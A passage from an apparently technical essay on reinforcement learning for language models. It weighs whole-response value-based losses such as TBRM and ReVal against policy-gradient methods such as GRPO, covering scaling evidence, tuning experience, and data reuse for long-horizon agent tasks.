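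Computing the logits with 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between the generation and training software, mattered even more in those early experiments. It raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger gain than most of the differences between value-based methods and GRPO.

All the losses in the study were policy gradients. TBRM and ReVal led GRPO by one or two points, but their main experiments ended after 760 and 650 steps, while ScaleRL's longest run had 7,400. Those leads could grow, vanish or reverse with more training. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to divide sampling compute when training language models, cites a 2025 work called "Scaling laws for value-based RL", but no published study has fitted scaling curves to value-based losses for reasoning models.

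The lack of scaling curves for TBRM is a good reason for a company not to risk a large budget on it, but it isn't evidence that TBRM scales badly. The lack of curves also perpetuates itself, because large laboratories use methods that researchers have already measured, and those choices determine what researchers measure next.

### Tuning knowledge and habit

Software is a minor obstacle for whole-response losses. Wang and colleagues implemented ReVal in verl, a standard training library, which they also used for their GRPO experiments. Generation, scoring and weight updates stay the same, and only the loss formula changes.

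Experience with the settings is harder to transfer. Users of policy gradients can draw on many published fixes. For example, DAPO's higher clip limit has become a common default, and ScaleRL adopted the precision fix from MiniMax's report. ReVal's users have far less published guidance on how to choose $\beta$ and when to replace the reference model. The two conflicting tests of TBRM suggest that such tuning matters a lot.

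Habit probably plays a part, but it can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot used a squared loss for two generations of models, so its engineers had the software and the experience, and they still switched to a clipped policy gradient. Even if the change had more to do with clipping than with the squared loss, a lab familiar with squared losses evidently saw no decisive reason to keep them.

The more basic problem is that developers have little incentive to switch to TBRM. Switching brings new settings and new risks, but on fresh responses the update is still, on average, a policy gradient. It would make sense if it allowed much more reuse of old responses or much better credit assignment for single steps. Whole-response losses have not clearly allowed that much reuse, and they are not designed to assign credit to single steps.

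### Do long agent tasks change the balance?

The argument that fresh data is easy to generate is weaker for agents. Park accepts that methods requiring many fresh responses work well for language models, where generating them is easy, but lists computer-use agents among the applications that need better off-policy learning. Wei and colleagues allowed their terminal agents up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. When attempts are that long, generating groups of 16 for the same task takes a lot of compute, and reusing old attempts would save the most time.

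So far, large laboratories have met the need for fresh data at least partly by generating more of it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system in which a single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, isolated environments where agents can execute code, and interrupted attempts can resume where they stopped. Such engineering makes fresh data cheaper, which reduces the pressure to change algorithms, at least for companies that can afford the hardware.

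In agent tasks, a method could also shorten the horizon by estimating values only at the end of each turn instead of after every token. With an error of 0.001 per bootstrapped step, the errors would add up to at most 0.064 over 64 turns, but could reach 66 over 65,536 tokens. 64 turns is below the 100 or so decisions at which Park expects trouble. However, the maximum would then be taken over whole messages. There are far too many of those to compare, so the method would have to sample a few candidates or average over what the policy usually writes.

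Whole-response losses have a different problem with agents. Their main advantage on old data is that their minimum doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses, but this holds only if transitions are deterministic. If an agent sends a request to a website that fails half the time, two attempts with identical actions can get different scores, and no policy makes both residuals zero. This only adds noise when the attempts are fresh, but it can shift the minimum away from the best policy when they are old. The theoretical case for reusing data with these losses is therefore weakest for agents, even though reuse would help most there.
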